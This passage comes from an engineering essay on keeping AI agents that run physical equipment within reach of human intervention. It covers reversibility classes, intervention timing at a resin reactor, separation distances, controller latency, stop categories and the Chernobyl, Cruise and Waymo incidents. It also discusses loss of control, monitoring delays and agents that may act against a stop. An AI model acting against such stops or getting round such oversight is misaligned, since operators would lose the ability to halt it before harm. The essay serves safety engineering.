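A plant needs a small number of classes that people can apply consistently. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, uses four:

- R0: the action has no external effect.
- R1: the action is automatically reversible.
- R2: reversing the action takes effort or compensation.
- R3: the action is irreversible.

The system's operator declares a class for each action the agent can take and the class at which human approval becomes mandatory. Srivastava rates every irreversible consequence as high, even if its severity is only moderate, and does not lower the rating when a safeguard exists. STPA likewise keeps a safeguarded command on its list, because the safeguard might fail.

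R-BED is a proposal that nobody has tested in practice. Its worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds and could irreversibly expose one customer's data to another. A refund has much the same effect whenever the agent issues it, but opening a feed valve may be harmless at one moment and disastrous an hour later. For equipment, it seems better to classify each command together with the state the equipment is in when the agent sends it. The analysts also have to set a tolerance, because otherwise ordinary wear would put every movement in R3.

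The sorting can then go as follows:

1. Take a command from the list and the worst state of the equipment in which the agent could send it.
2. Go through the seven kinds of lasting effect and note each one that the command could cause.
3. For each effect, write down the desired state, the deadline, the tolerance and the cost limit.
4. Name the action that would reverse or compensate for the effect, and what that action needs in order to work. Assume that it starts only after a person or device has noticed the problem, and leave out emergency safeguards such as the trip.
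5. Give the command the worst class among its effects. If nobody can show that the reversing action works, use R3.

The fourth step excludes the trip for the same reason that Srivastava does not lower a rating. The table of the feed valve counted the trip because it showed what people could still do at each moment, and a class is meant to show how bad the command could be without it. For the reactor, the results might look like this:

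| Action and state | What reverses or compensates for it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests a setting that the software only logs | Nothing needed | R0 |
| The agent reduces the cooling slightly, with little unreacted material | The controller increases it again | R1 |
| The agent raises the feed, with the uncooled peak staying below 110 °C | Less feed later | R2 |
| The agent raises the feed, with the uncooled peak going above 110 °C | Nothing, if the cooling fails | R3 |
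| The agent slows the stirrer below its minimum while the contents react | Nothing certain to come before the inhibitor is needed | R3 |
| The trip injects the inhibitor | A new batch and a full inhibitor tank | R2 |

The stirrer is the easiest entry to misclassify. Its motor regains full speed in seconds, so the command looks like R1, but the trip may not work until the motor is back at full speed. The class has to describe the effect on the vessel, not the motor's movement.

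The two feed entries differ only in the state of the vessel. If "raise the feed" were a single command, its worst case would make it R3, yet the agent could hardly run the reactor without it. Splitting the command at a peak of 110 °C brings back the limit on unreacted material and lets the plant permit the first version and block the second. This works only if the plant can calculate the peak reliably.

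The order of the commands also matters. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, software engineers now divide the steps of a saga into those that have a compensation, a pivot, and those that come after the pivot. Once the pivot has committed, the saga can only go forward, and the system repeats the later steps until they succeed. The reactor's pivot is the start of the reaction. Operators can drain the vessel and perhaps reuse the material before that point, but afterwards they normally keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has finished. Cooling can't fail and be retried indefinitely like a software step, so the plant should check the cooling, the stirrer and the inhibitor tank before the reaction starts.

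### Letting the AI estimate reversibility

Researchers have also tried to train AI systems to recognize which actions they can undo. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots with one policy for the task and another for returning to the start. If the return looked unlikely to succeed, the return policy took over. In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two observations came first. If the order is easy to tell, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible.

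Other researchers changed the score the AI tries to maximise. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalised changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. These penalties reduced side effects in small simulated worlds, but doing nothing is a poor baseline for a reactor, because the vessel may overheat if the agent stops adjusting the cooling while the contents react.

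Learned estimates also need examples, and the most important ones are accidents. Zhao and colleagues note that delayed feedback can help retrain a system but cannot repair an irreversible action. Later work on agents that operate software tools turned to explicit safeguards. In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed giving such agents an undo function and limiting the damage they could do. In R-BED, people declare the classes in advance. At a plant, a learned estimate might still help analysts find commands they have put in too low a class, but they should not lower a command's class because of one.

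### Events that leave no time to intervene

Monitoring and intervening during operation do not reduce the probability of one kind of irreversible event. Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve prove this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), using a mathematical model of AI agents that trade, make payments or change software.

In the model, an agent's level of risk drifts and fluctuates. Monitors measure it at intervals, and a controller can slow the agent down or reset its state. Separately, an irreversible event, such as a payment going out, occurs at random at an average rate of Λ per year. The proof assumes that this event takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it. It also assumes that the rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that the controller cannot change it during operation.

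The rest follows quickly. Since no intervention affects the rate, the number of events in T years follows a Poisson distribution with mean ΛT, whatever the controller does. The probability of at least one event is therefore

1 − e^(−ΛT).

At an average of one event per hundred years, the probability of at least one event in ten years is about 9.5%, regardless of the number of monitors. The only way to reduce it is to lower Λ by taking the action away from the agent beforehand. Trading firms do this with a fixed limit that rejects an oversized order before it reaches the market.

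The assumption about the rate is the weak point. Nagaraj and Lee defend it by arguing that the controller learns of the event only when it happens. That is true of a monitor that waits for the event, but a monitor can also look for earlier signs. If an agent begins to behave strangely at noon and someone disconnects it at half past twelve, it cannot send a payment at one o'clock. The model allows a higher rate while an agent is misbehaving, but it excludes this case by assuming that no intervention can end the misbehaviour. The simulation that accompanies the proof cannot test the assumption, because it generates the events independently of the controller. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption.

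A controller can usually influence when harm in a plant occurs, or whether it occurs at all. A reactor heating up to 110 °C, for example, first passes through 95 °C, and the cooling affects it throughout. Nagaraj and Lee explicitly exclude events that a controller can influence in this way, so their result has little bearing on a reactor that is still below its point of no return, where an intervention can work if it arrives early enough.

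A mechanical press with a full-revolution clutch completes its stroke once it has started, whatever the operator does next. If a camera detects a hand under the press during the stroke, it is too late to stop it, so a guard has to keep the hand out. Similarly, a crane can't stop its load once it has released it, so any protection has to be in place before the release.

Prevention is also less complete for machinery than for payments. A bank can stop an agent from making any wrong payments by removing its access to payments. An agent that runs a reactor needs access to the feed valve, and even without an agent, the vessel could overheat if the cooling pump failed.

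The most useful case for engineers is an event that takes some time. Nagaraj and Lee note that the controller then gains some influence, and that the case approaches the reversible one as this time grows beyond the delay for detection and reaction. In finance, a settlement delay or a confirmation step can provide the time. At the reactor, engineers could fit a plate with a small opening in the feed pipe to limit the flow even when the valve is fully open. If the plate reduced the rise in the uncooled peak from 2 degrees a minute to half a degree, the peak would take 40 minutes to go from 90 °C to 110 °C instead of 10.

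## Working out whether an intervention can arrive in time

Slowing a reactor's feed so that a dangerous state takes 40 minutes to develop instead of 10 helps only if a person or device can intervene within 40 minutes. To check this, engineers compare the time before the harm becomes unavoidable with the time from the first sign of trouble until the intervention takes physical effect.

### The point of no return

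A failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast for its brakes to prevent a collision. The car is still undamaged, but the mistake happened earlier, when the driver had room to brake. The paper's method for repairing a faulty controller therefore searches backwards from the failure until it finds a step at which a different action would have helped.

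The states from which some course of action still avoids the harm form the viability kernel, and equipment passes its point of no return when it leaves this set. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give the formal definition. Let F be the set of failure states, and let φ(t; x, u) be the state at time t of equipment that starts in state x under the control u. The viability kernel is then

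V = {x : for some u, φ(t; x, u) is outside F at every time t ≥ 0}.

While the state is in V, some control can keep it out of F. Once the state leaves V, it reaches F within a finite time under any control.

For the reactor, let F contain every state in which the contents are above 110 °C and still reacting. The states in V depend on which interventions u may include. If u includes only cooling, V ends where the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The inhibitor extends V to higher temperatures, but only while the stirrer can mix it in. So once the vessel is too hot for the jacket alone to control, slowing the stirrer can take the vessel out of V even if its temperature does not change.

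A plant can also pass a point of no return for production while it is still safe. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated 20 fault scenarios at a chemical plant run by language-model agents. In four scenarios where a condenser lost its cooling, they found no single action by the agent that would have kept the plant running, though a combination might have. Eleven independent safety functions could still shut the plant down.

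### Adding up the delays

The definition of V allows the best possible control to start at once. Real interventions have to go through five stages first: a sensor detects the problem, a person or program decides what to do, the decision travels to the equipment, a valve or brake moves, and the process responds. The intervention arrives in time if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(actuate) + t(respond) < t(available).

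The time available is the process safety time, which runs from a dangerous fault, or the crossing of a stated limit, until harm occurs if nothing intervenes. A figure for it means little unless its start and end are given. After the reactor's feed valve opens wide, the contents take 20 minutes to reach 95 °C, where the trip acts, and another 5 minutes to reach 110 °C. The calculation below uses only the last 300 seconds, from when the true temperature passes 95 °C until it reaches 110 °C.

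Suppose the trip logic has failed, and an operator who sees the alarm at 95 °C has to inject the inhibitor by hand. The decision times are invented, and a plant would need to measure how long its own operators take to decide.

| Stage | Automatic trip | Quick operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor registers the temperature | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Logic or operator decides | 1 s | 180 s | 300 s |
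| Decision reaches the valve | Negligible | 11 s | 11 s |
| Valve opens | 9 s | 9 s | 9 s |
| Inhibitor spreads and stops the reaction | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 90 s | 280 s | 400 s |
| Left over from 300 s | 210 s | 20 s | −100 s |

The slow operator makes the right decision and carries it out correctly, but the inhibitor takes effect 100 seconds too late. The quick operator succeeds with 20 seconds to spare. Both operators rely on the same sensor, valve and inhibitor as the trip, so an operator is a backup only for the trip's logic.

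The vessel heats faster and faster over the 300 seconds it takes to climb 15 degrees, because a hotter reaction releases heat more quickly. If the heating rate doubles every 10 °C, the first five degrees take 136 seconds and the last five take 68. The latest temperature at which an intervention can start depends on how long it takes. To finish before the vessel reaches 110 °C, the trip, which takes 90 seconds, has to begin before about 103.7 °C. The quick operator needs 280 seconds and has to begin by 95.6 °C, and the slow operator needs 400 seconds and has to begin by 92.2 °C.

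This acceleration also means that a straight-line forecast overestimates the time left. In viability theory, the exit function gives the time until a state leaves a chosen set. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes estimating it for AI agents by extending the recent trend of a safety score in a straight line, with a check for trends that are not straight. For the reactor at 95 °C, a straight line through the current heating rate would reach 110 °C after 483 seconds instead of 300, which would suggest that the slow operator has time to spare.

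### What oversight has to be faster than

A common rule holds that oversight must be faster than the system it oversees. For physical equipment, this means faster than the physical process, regardless of how fast the AI model acts. If an agent sends ten commands a second to a vessel that takes minutes to overheat, an operator who gets an early enough alarm can still prevent the harm. But nobody can intervene during the stroke of a mechanical press, even if the agent starts it only once an hour.

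Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably restrict, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. In their study of coding agents, they question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is adequate given how fast the agents act. At the reactor, a warning 30 minutes after the valve opened would come five minutes after the vessel had passed 110 °C.

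An average response time can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the quick operator handles 90% of demands and the slow operator handles the other 10%. The average total is 0.9 × 280 + 0.1 × 400 = 292 seconds, which is within the limit, yet the intervention fails 10% of the time. Reliability therefore depends on the probability that the total exceeds the time available, not on the average total.

Adding up the slowest credible time for each stage gives a safe upper limit on how long an intervention will take. This limit may be too pessimistic if the stages are rarely slow together, but an overloaded control room can easily delay detection, decision and transmission at once.

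### A hand approaching a machine

Around machinery, engineers usually start from the stopping time and work out how far away people have to be. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, calls this the separation distance. It is the minimum distance between a protective device and the danger zone that keeps a person from reaching the danger before it has ceased. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

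S = K × T + D + Z.

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time from the sensor's activation until the machine no longer poses the risk. D is how far someone can reach past the device before it reacts. Z covers other allowances, such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

Suppose a light curtain can stop a robot in a total of 0.4 seconds. At the standard hand speed of 2,000 mm/s, a hand would travel 800 mm in that time. Because this is more than 500 mm, the standard allows a speed of 1,600 mm/s instead, which reduces the distance to 640 mm before allowances.

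If engineers measure T, they take the highest of ten measurements. That value is much better than the average, but it is not an upper limit. If stopping times vary randomly, the next stop has a one-in-eleven chance of being slower than all ten, though probably by very little.

Allowances can more than double the distance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association, gives the example of a robot under an overhead camera system, with K = 1,600 mm/s and T = 0.3 seconds. The basic distance is 480 mm. The total is 973 mm with a camera that can detect an upper arm, because it can still miss a forearm and hand. With a slightly coarser camera, which can miss a whole arm, the total rises to 1,450 mm.

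A robot that moves towards the person needs even more space. Suppose it travels at 1,000 mm/s, starts braking after 0.1 seconds and stops 0.3 seconds later. It covers 100 mm before braking and 150 mm while braking, so the required distance rises from 640 mm to 890 mm. The formula for moving hazards also includes any acceleration before the brakes act. For a robot under AI control, the calculation should use the maximum acceleration the motors can deliver, because the model might command it even if it never has before.

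ISO says the distance does not apply to people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, to children under 14, or to objects the machine throws out.

### How long AI controllers take

If the stop signal has to pass through an AI model, T includes the model's delay. At 1,600 mm/s, every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 160 mm to the distance. Recent measurements show how much this delay varies.

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines measured computing times with assumed network delays to estimate totals of 37.8 milliseconds for a nearby server over Wi-Fi, 72.8 for a computer on the robot and 217.9 for a slow cloud connection. *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) reports 150.5 milliseconds on a smaller on-board computer. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) reports 70.1 and 675.7 milliseconds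 for two models that guide an endoscope, both run on the same hardware.

The model's computing time is only part of the delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports that the camera image took about 50 milliseconds to reach the computer, the model took 62, and the arm took 15 to follow the command. The total was about 127 milliseconds, about twice the model's computing time.

Many robots also carry out a batch of movements before they process a new image. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm performed 25 actions over 1.25 seconds and then waited for the next batch. The wait ranged from 111 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds, depending on the computing set-up. If a hand appears just after the camera has taken an image, the robot finishes that wait, performs the whole batch and waits again before it can respond. With a wait of L seconds, the worst case is

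2L + 1.25,

or about 1.5 seconds on the fastest set-up and 8.6 on the slowest. In that time a hand could travel between 2.4 and 13.7 metres, so a protective stop needs its own sensor and circuit.

Language models that reason in text take seconds to make a decision. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models controlled the temperature of a simulated room. A small model averaged 3.84 seconds per decision, GPT-4o averaged 4.50 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 6.28. These averages include retries, because a checking program sent wrong answers back. The small model averaged 0.38 retries per decision. If every attempt takes equally long, a decision with three retries would take the small model about 11 seconds, almost three times its average.

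A complete response to a fault takes longer still. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that plan a recovery, test it in a simulation and revise it if necessary. On a simulated mixing plant, this took an average of 32.7 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.7 with GPT-4o-mini. At the reactor, the slower time plus the sensor, valve and inhibitor delays would total about 130 seconds, well within the 300 available. Reliability is a stronger objection than speed, because GPT-4o-mini failed in 9 of 60 runs. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60, and both are old, small models, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

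Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the surroundings change. In Wen and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to put a bowl on a moving plate. When the plate moved at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. When the plate was almost stationary, even a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the rate by only a few percentage points.

Letting the robot keep moving while the model computes recovered some of the lost success. But the robot is then acting on an older image, which is a poor default near people.

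Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the process stable. They liken a failed model call to a lost network message, after which the last setting stays in force. If the supervisor updates a setting every 60 seconds and takes 6 seconds to decide, the setting can be based on readings up to 66 seconds old, or 126 seconds old after one failed call.

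Other designs separate fast and slow decisions differently. In *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026), the controller never calls the language model during operation, so the model's reasoning adds no delay. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) combines quick reactions with slower planning, which did better than either alone as time pressure grew.

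### What to do when the time is too short

Engineers can slow the process to lengthen the time available, or they can shorten the intervention. If a more dilute raw material halved the reactor's heating rate, the time available would rise from 300 seconds to 600, and even the slow operator would have 200 seconds to spare.

Limiting the agent's commands has a similar effect. Let r be the fastest rise in a dangerous quantity that the permitted commands can cause, τ the time an intervention takes and M the margin before the limit. The plant needs

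r × τ < M.

The slow operator needs 340 seconds to close the feed, which doesn't require waiting for the inhibitor. If an alarm sounds as soon as the valve opens wide, the peak temperature without cooling rises by about 11 degrees in that time. A peak that started at 90 °C would reach only about 101 °C, but one that started at 100 °C would pass 110 °C. If the agent normally runs the vessel with a peak of 100 °C, the plant has to cap the feed so that the peak rises by no more than 1.7 degrees a minute. Limiting how often the agent may send commands is not enough by itself, because a single command can open the valve fully.

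Setting the alarm at 90 °C instead of 95 °C also gives the operator another 192 seconds at the heating rate assumed above, so the slow operator finishes 92 seconds before the limit. The trip can stay at 95 °C, since lowering it too would ruin more batches. But 90 °C is only ten degrees above normal operation, and operators may react more slowly if the alarm often sounds for no good reason.

If people are still too slow, the plant has to automate the intervention. An AI agent or operator can sometimes try a milder remedy first, as in *From Detection to Action*, where the safety system takes over if the agents find no safe plan in time. At the reactor, the logic, valve and inhibitor need 70 seconds once the sensor has registered the temperature. The latest possible handover is therefore 230 seconds after the vessel passes 95 °C, and a much earlier one would be sensible. The timer that triggers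 the handover should run in the safety system, because an agent that has stopped responding can't hand over control.

If none of this is enough, the agent should not have the command. ISO takes the same approach to machinery. If the required distance does not fit the site, the designers have to change the machine or its safeguards and recalculate.

### Faults that nobody detects

If no sensor or person would notice a fault, the detection time has no upper limit, and the intervention fails the test no matter how fast the valve is. The drifting sensor in the timber kiln was one such fault.

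If regular checks reliably reveal a fault, it can go undetected for no longer than the interval between checks. An eight-hour interval is far too long for a fault that is already heating the vessel. It can be acceptable for a hidden fault in a safeguard, such as a stuck inhibitor valve, but the plant may then run without that protection for up to eight hours.

With a drifting sensor, limiting the error is more useful than limiting the time. At the reactor, a sensor that reads 5 °C too low delays the trip until the true temperature is 100 °C, which cuts the time available from 300 seconds to 164. The trip can still act in time, but the quick operator cannot. If a second, accurate sensor raises an alarm when the two readings differ by 2 °C, the trip acts at 97 °C at the latest, with 240 seconds available. That is still too little for the quick operator, so a plant that relies on this operator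 needs a tighter comparison or an earlier alarm. Two sensors in the same badly mixed part of the vessel could also agree while both readings are misleading.

### The limits of calculating the boundary

For simple equipment, a computer can calculate the viability kernel by dividing the possible states into a grid and working out which points still allow an escape. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware, and its five-variable example has about 159 million grid points. The simulated plant in Vyas and Mercangöz's study has 41 variables that change over time, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁴¹ points.

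*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that calculating the set takes seconds to minutes even for small problems. Engineers therefore generally calculate it in advance and have the equipment look up the result.

A calculation on a finite grid may also classify unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). The method proposed in the paper avoids this error at any grid size by overestimating the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

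Kresse and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always determine which states are reachable in sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, so a faster computer would not remove this limit. Their method encloses the possible states in boxes that are slightly too large. If no box contains a failure state, the controller is safe. Otherwise, it may still be safe, but the method can't confirm it.

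A smaller model is often enough for a plant. The reactor model might use only the temperature, the amount of unreacted material, the stirrer speed and the cooling water temperature. With 100 values for each, the grid has 100 million points, fewer than in the five-variable example. The engineers then have to fix everything the model leaves out at its worst credible value, such as the dirtiest cooling jacket they would tolerate, and the calculated boundary holds only while the plant stays within those values.

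## Choosing a safe state and a way of reaching it

A timely intervention is useless if it leaves the equipment in a dangerous condition. Some equipment is safe only while it runs, so stopping everything is not always safe. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, their order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, uses this and many other cases to argue that stopping is a sequence of steps rather than a single act.

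### How long a safe state lasts

A safe state usually depends on something that can run out. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. This made the locomotive safe but stopped it from supplying air to the brakes. The air leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre and killed 47 people.

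For the reactor, suppose an operator closes the feed when the contents are at 88 °C and would reach 120 °C without cooling. The unreacted material can still heat them by 32 degrees. To stay below 110 °C even if the cooling then fails, this has to fall to 22 degrees. If half of the remaining material reacts every 30 minutes while the jacket holds the vessel at 88 °C, that takes

30 × log₂(32/22) ≈ 16 minutes.

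A safe state has to last until the danger has passed or until someone can move the equipment to another safe state. For example, a backup supply of cooling water that lasts an hour is enough, but ten minutes' worth is not.

### Five interventions, from mild to severe

Interventions differ in how much of the equipment's normal operation they take away. A more severe one isn't necessarily safer.

The mildest option is to limit speed or range while the AI keeps working. Operators can use a limit on weak evidence, because little is lost if the warning was false. One limit on range came in November 2026, when the robotaxi company Waymo had to leave California's freeways after problems in construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Limits fail when the danger already exists or falls within what they still allow.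 Capping the reactor's feed does nothing about raw material that has already built up. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm, but at least two of its cars still came to a halt in the rain, one blocking traffic at a flooded junction.

A hold freezes the equipment where it is. It takes effect quickly and the AI can resume within seconds, which suits a robot arm when someone walks past. But holding a setting doesn't always hold the state of the equipment. If a reactor's feed valve is frozen wide open, material keeps flowing in. A hovering drone can hold its position only until its battery runs out.

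Handing over to a conventional controller removes the AI from control and keeps production going. This works if the conventional controller can manage the plant in its present condition, which engineers may never have tested. The transfer itself can also cause a sudden change. If the AI has set the cooling to 90% and the conventional controller starts from its own stored value of 40%, more than half the cooling is lost at once. The controller should start from the current valve positions and change them gradually. Like the AI, it also needs trustworthy sensors.

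In a controlled stop, the equipment stays powered while it goes through a planned sequence, such as slowing an arm along its path. This avoids most of the damage an abrupt halt can do. It takes longer, though, and needs working motors, sensors and control programs. If the fault is in one of those, the sequence may never finish.

Of the ways to reach a safe state, removing power relies least on the faulty system. A relay can cut the supply to a motor whatever the software commands, so this is the natural last resort for many machines. It fails when power is needed to prevent harm, as with a cooling pump or a magnet holding up a load.

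### The three stop categories

Machine builders use three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop is controlled but leaves the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could move again.

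| Equipment | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes clamp the joints; the arm may leave its path or drop its load | The arm slows along its path, then the brakes clamp | Motors hold the arm still, ready to resume |
| Walking robot | It falls over | It crouches or sits, then switches off | It stands and balances until the battery runs down |
| Reactor | The feed closes, but the pump and stirrer stop | The feed closes; cooling and stirring run until the reaction is over, then switch off | The feed closes; cooling and stirring stay on |

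For an arm, category 1 is usually the best emergency stop, with category 2 for short interruptions. A timer can cut the power after a second or two even if the controlled slowdown fails, because the brakes will hold the arm. A walking robot also needs category 1, so that it can crouch before it loses power. A balance fault can make crouching impossible, so people should stay out of the area it could fall into.

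IEC 60204-1 covers machines, not chemical processes, so its categories fit the reactor only by analogy. The reactor needs something like category 1, except that the pump and stirrer should lose power only when the remaining material could no longer heat the contents to 110 °C, rather than after a set time.

Process engineers often choose a safe position for each device rather than a single safe state for the whole plant. Equipment is then designed to move towards its safe state when it loses power or signal, which Perez describes as common practice, though the standard does not require it. Springs can close the reactor's feed valve and open its cooling valve. The stirrer needs a backup power supply because a spring cannot keep it turning for half an hour.

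### Escalators, process plants and railways

The categories describe a single machine, while Perez's distinction between simple, sequenced and networked stops also covers its surroundings. An escalator has a simple stop, because anyone can see the danger and pressing the button is usually safe. But an abrupt emergency stop can make riders fall, so escalators in Washington had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps over as much as 60 inches (1.5 metres).

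A process plant must be shut down in sequence, because closing valves or cutting power in the wrong order can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. A train that stops between stations affects the trains behind it and may leave its passengers in a tunnel, so on current trains the passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

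This arrangement can fail even when every device works. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, an operator who puts an AI agent on hold may try something more drastic if they cannot see that the hold has taken effect.

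One site can need all three kinds of stop. Suppose ten reactors share a cooling supply of 200 cubic metres an hour. Each uses 15 in normal operation and 40 during a controlled stop. One reactor can stop safely at any time, but if a faulty software update makes all ten stop together, they need 400 and only 200 is available. Perez adds a fourth kind of stop for AI agents, whose activity can be spread over several companies' systems and which may act against the stop.

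### An intervention people will use

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people tend to let a doubtful process keep running or find unofficial workarounds, because an emergency stop can mean an expensive interruption and a slow restart. He proposes a third option, a temporary intervention that changes what the system does for a limited time and then ends by itself.

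Herrmann's main example is the automatic emergency brake in a truck. When cars merge closely in front, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A button would suspend the system for a preset time and signal when it was active again. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand. A short pause demands the least, followed by taking over by hand and then by temporarily changing a threshold. Trying out a change to see its effect, scheduling one for later, and coordinating several processes demand even more.

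Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it with users. The argument about what users lose by intervening is still convincing, and it fits the behavior of the staff at Yokkaichi who telephoned a manager before stopping the AI. A pause button that interrupted production for a few minutes would have given them an easier choice.

Automatic return needs more care with a reactor than in the truck example, where the end of the timer restores a safeguard. A reactor's timer would return control to an agent that someone distrusted, and the vessel may have changed during the pause. When an agent controls equipment, a pause should therefore end with a conventional controller taking over or with a controlled stop, unless a person has checked the plant and confirmed that the agent may resume. Herrmann also suggests that the system might end an intervention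 that could lead to danger. An independent safeguard may reasonably do that, but the agent itself should not be able to.

### Chernobyl: a shutdown that first added power

The operators of reactor 4 at Chernobyl had a shutdown button that inserted all the control rods into the core. Fully inserted rods absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction, so the intended state was safe. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the process of inserting the rods was unsafe.

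Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began its 18-second descent, the graphite pushed the water out of the lower part of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

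On 26 April 1986 almost all the control rods were fully raised, and the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving nearly like separate reactors. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later. At a steady speed, the rods would have moved a sixth of the way down by then, and they stopped before they reached the bottom.

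The false assumption was that inserting the rods would reduce the power from the first moment, whatever state the reactor was in. The IAEA group considers the effect of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but says nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Falling coolant flow probably contributed. This uncertainty hardly matters for choosing how to stop a system, because the defect in the rods could have destroyed the reactor whether or not it did so that night. Engineers had found the defect at the Ignalina plant in 1983, and the chief designer told other plants he would correct it. He made no change, apparently because many people believed the conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

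The resin reactor could have a similar defect. Suppose its stop sequence begins by restarting a stalled stirrer so that the inhibitor can spread. If a layer of unmixed raw material has formed, the stirrer mixes it in and speeds up the reaction before the inhibitor takes effect. Engineers therefore have to check every stage of a stop, from every state in which the stop might begin, as well as its final state.

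### Cruise: a second movement after the stop

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with its regulator.

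The taxi moved again because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, according to a separate engineering investigation by the firm Exponent, reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Pulling over is normally sensible after a side impact because it gets the car out of traffic. Exponent also found that the taxi had not recognised that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track her.

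Cruise designed its taxi on the assumption that the kerb was safer than where the taxi stood. That assumption was false when a person was underneath, and the taxi could not reliably detect whether anyone was there. Remote supervision did not solve this problem. In an interview with a Cruise employee, one remote operator recalled seeing the taxi already pulling over.

After any collision that might involve a person, a car should stand still until someone has confirmed that the space around and beneath it is clear. Waiting unnecessarily may block a lane or get the car hit from behind, but that is much less serious than crushing someone by moving too soon. For the same reason, a robot arm that has pinned someone should not return to its home position automatically.

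### Waymo: safe for one car, unsafe for the street

Stopping can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation of their choice from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

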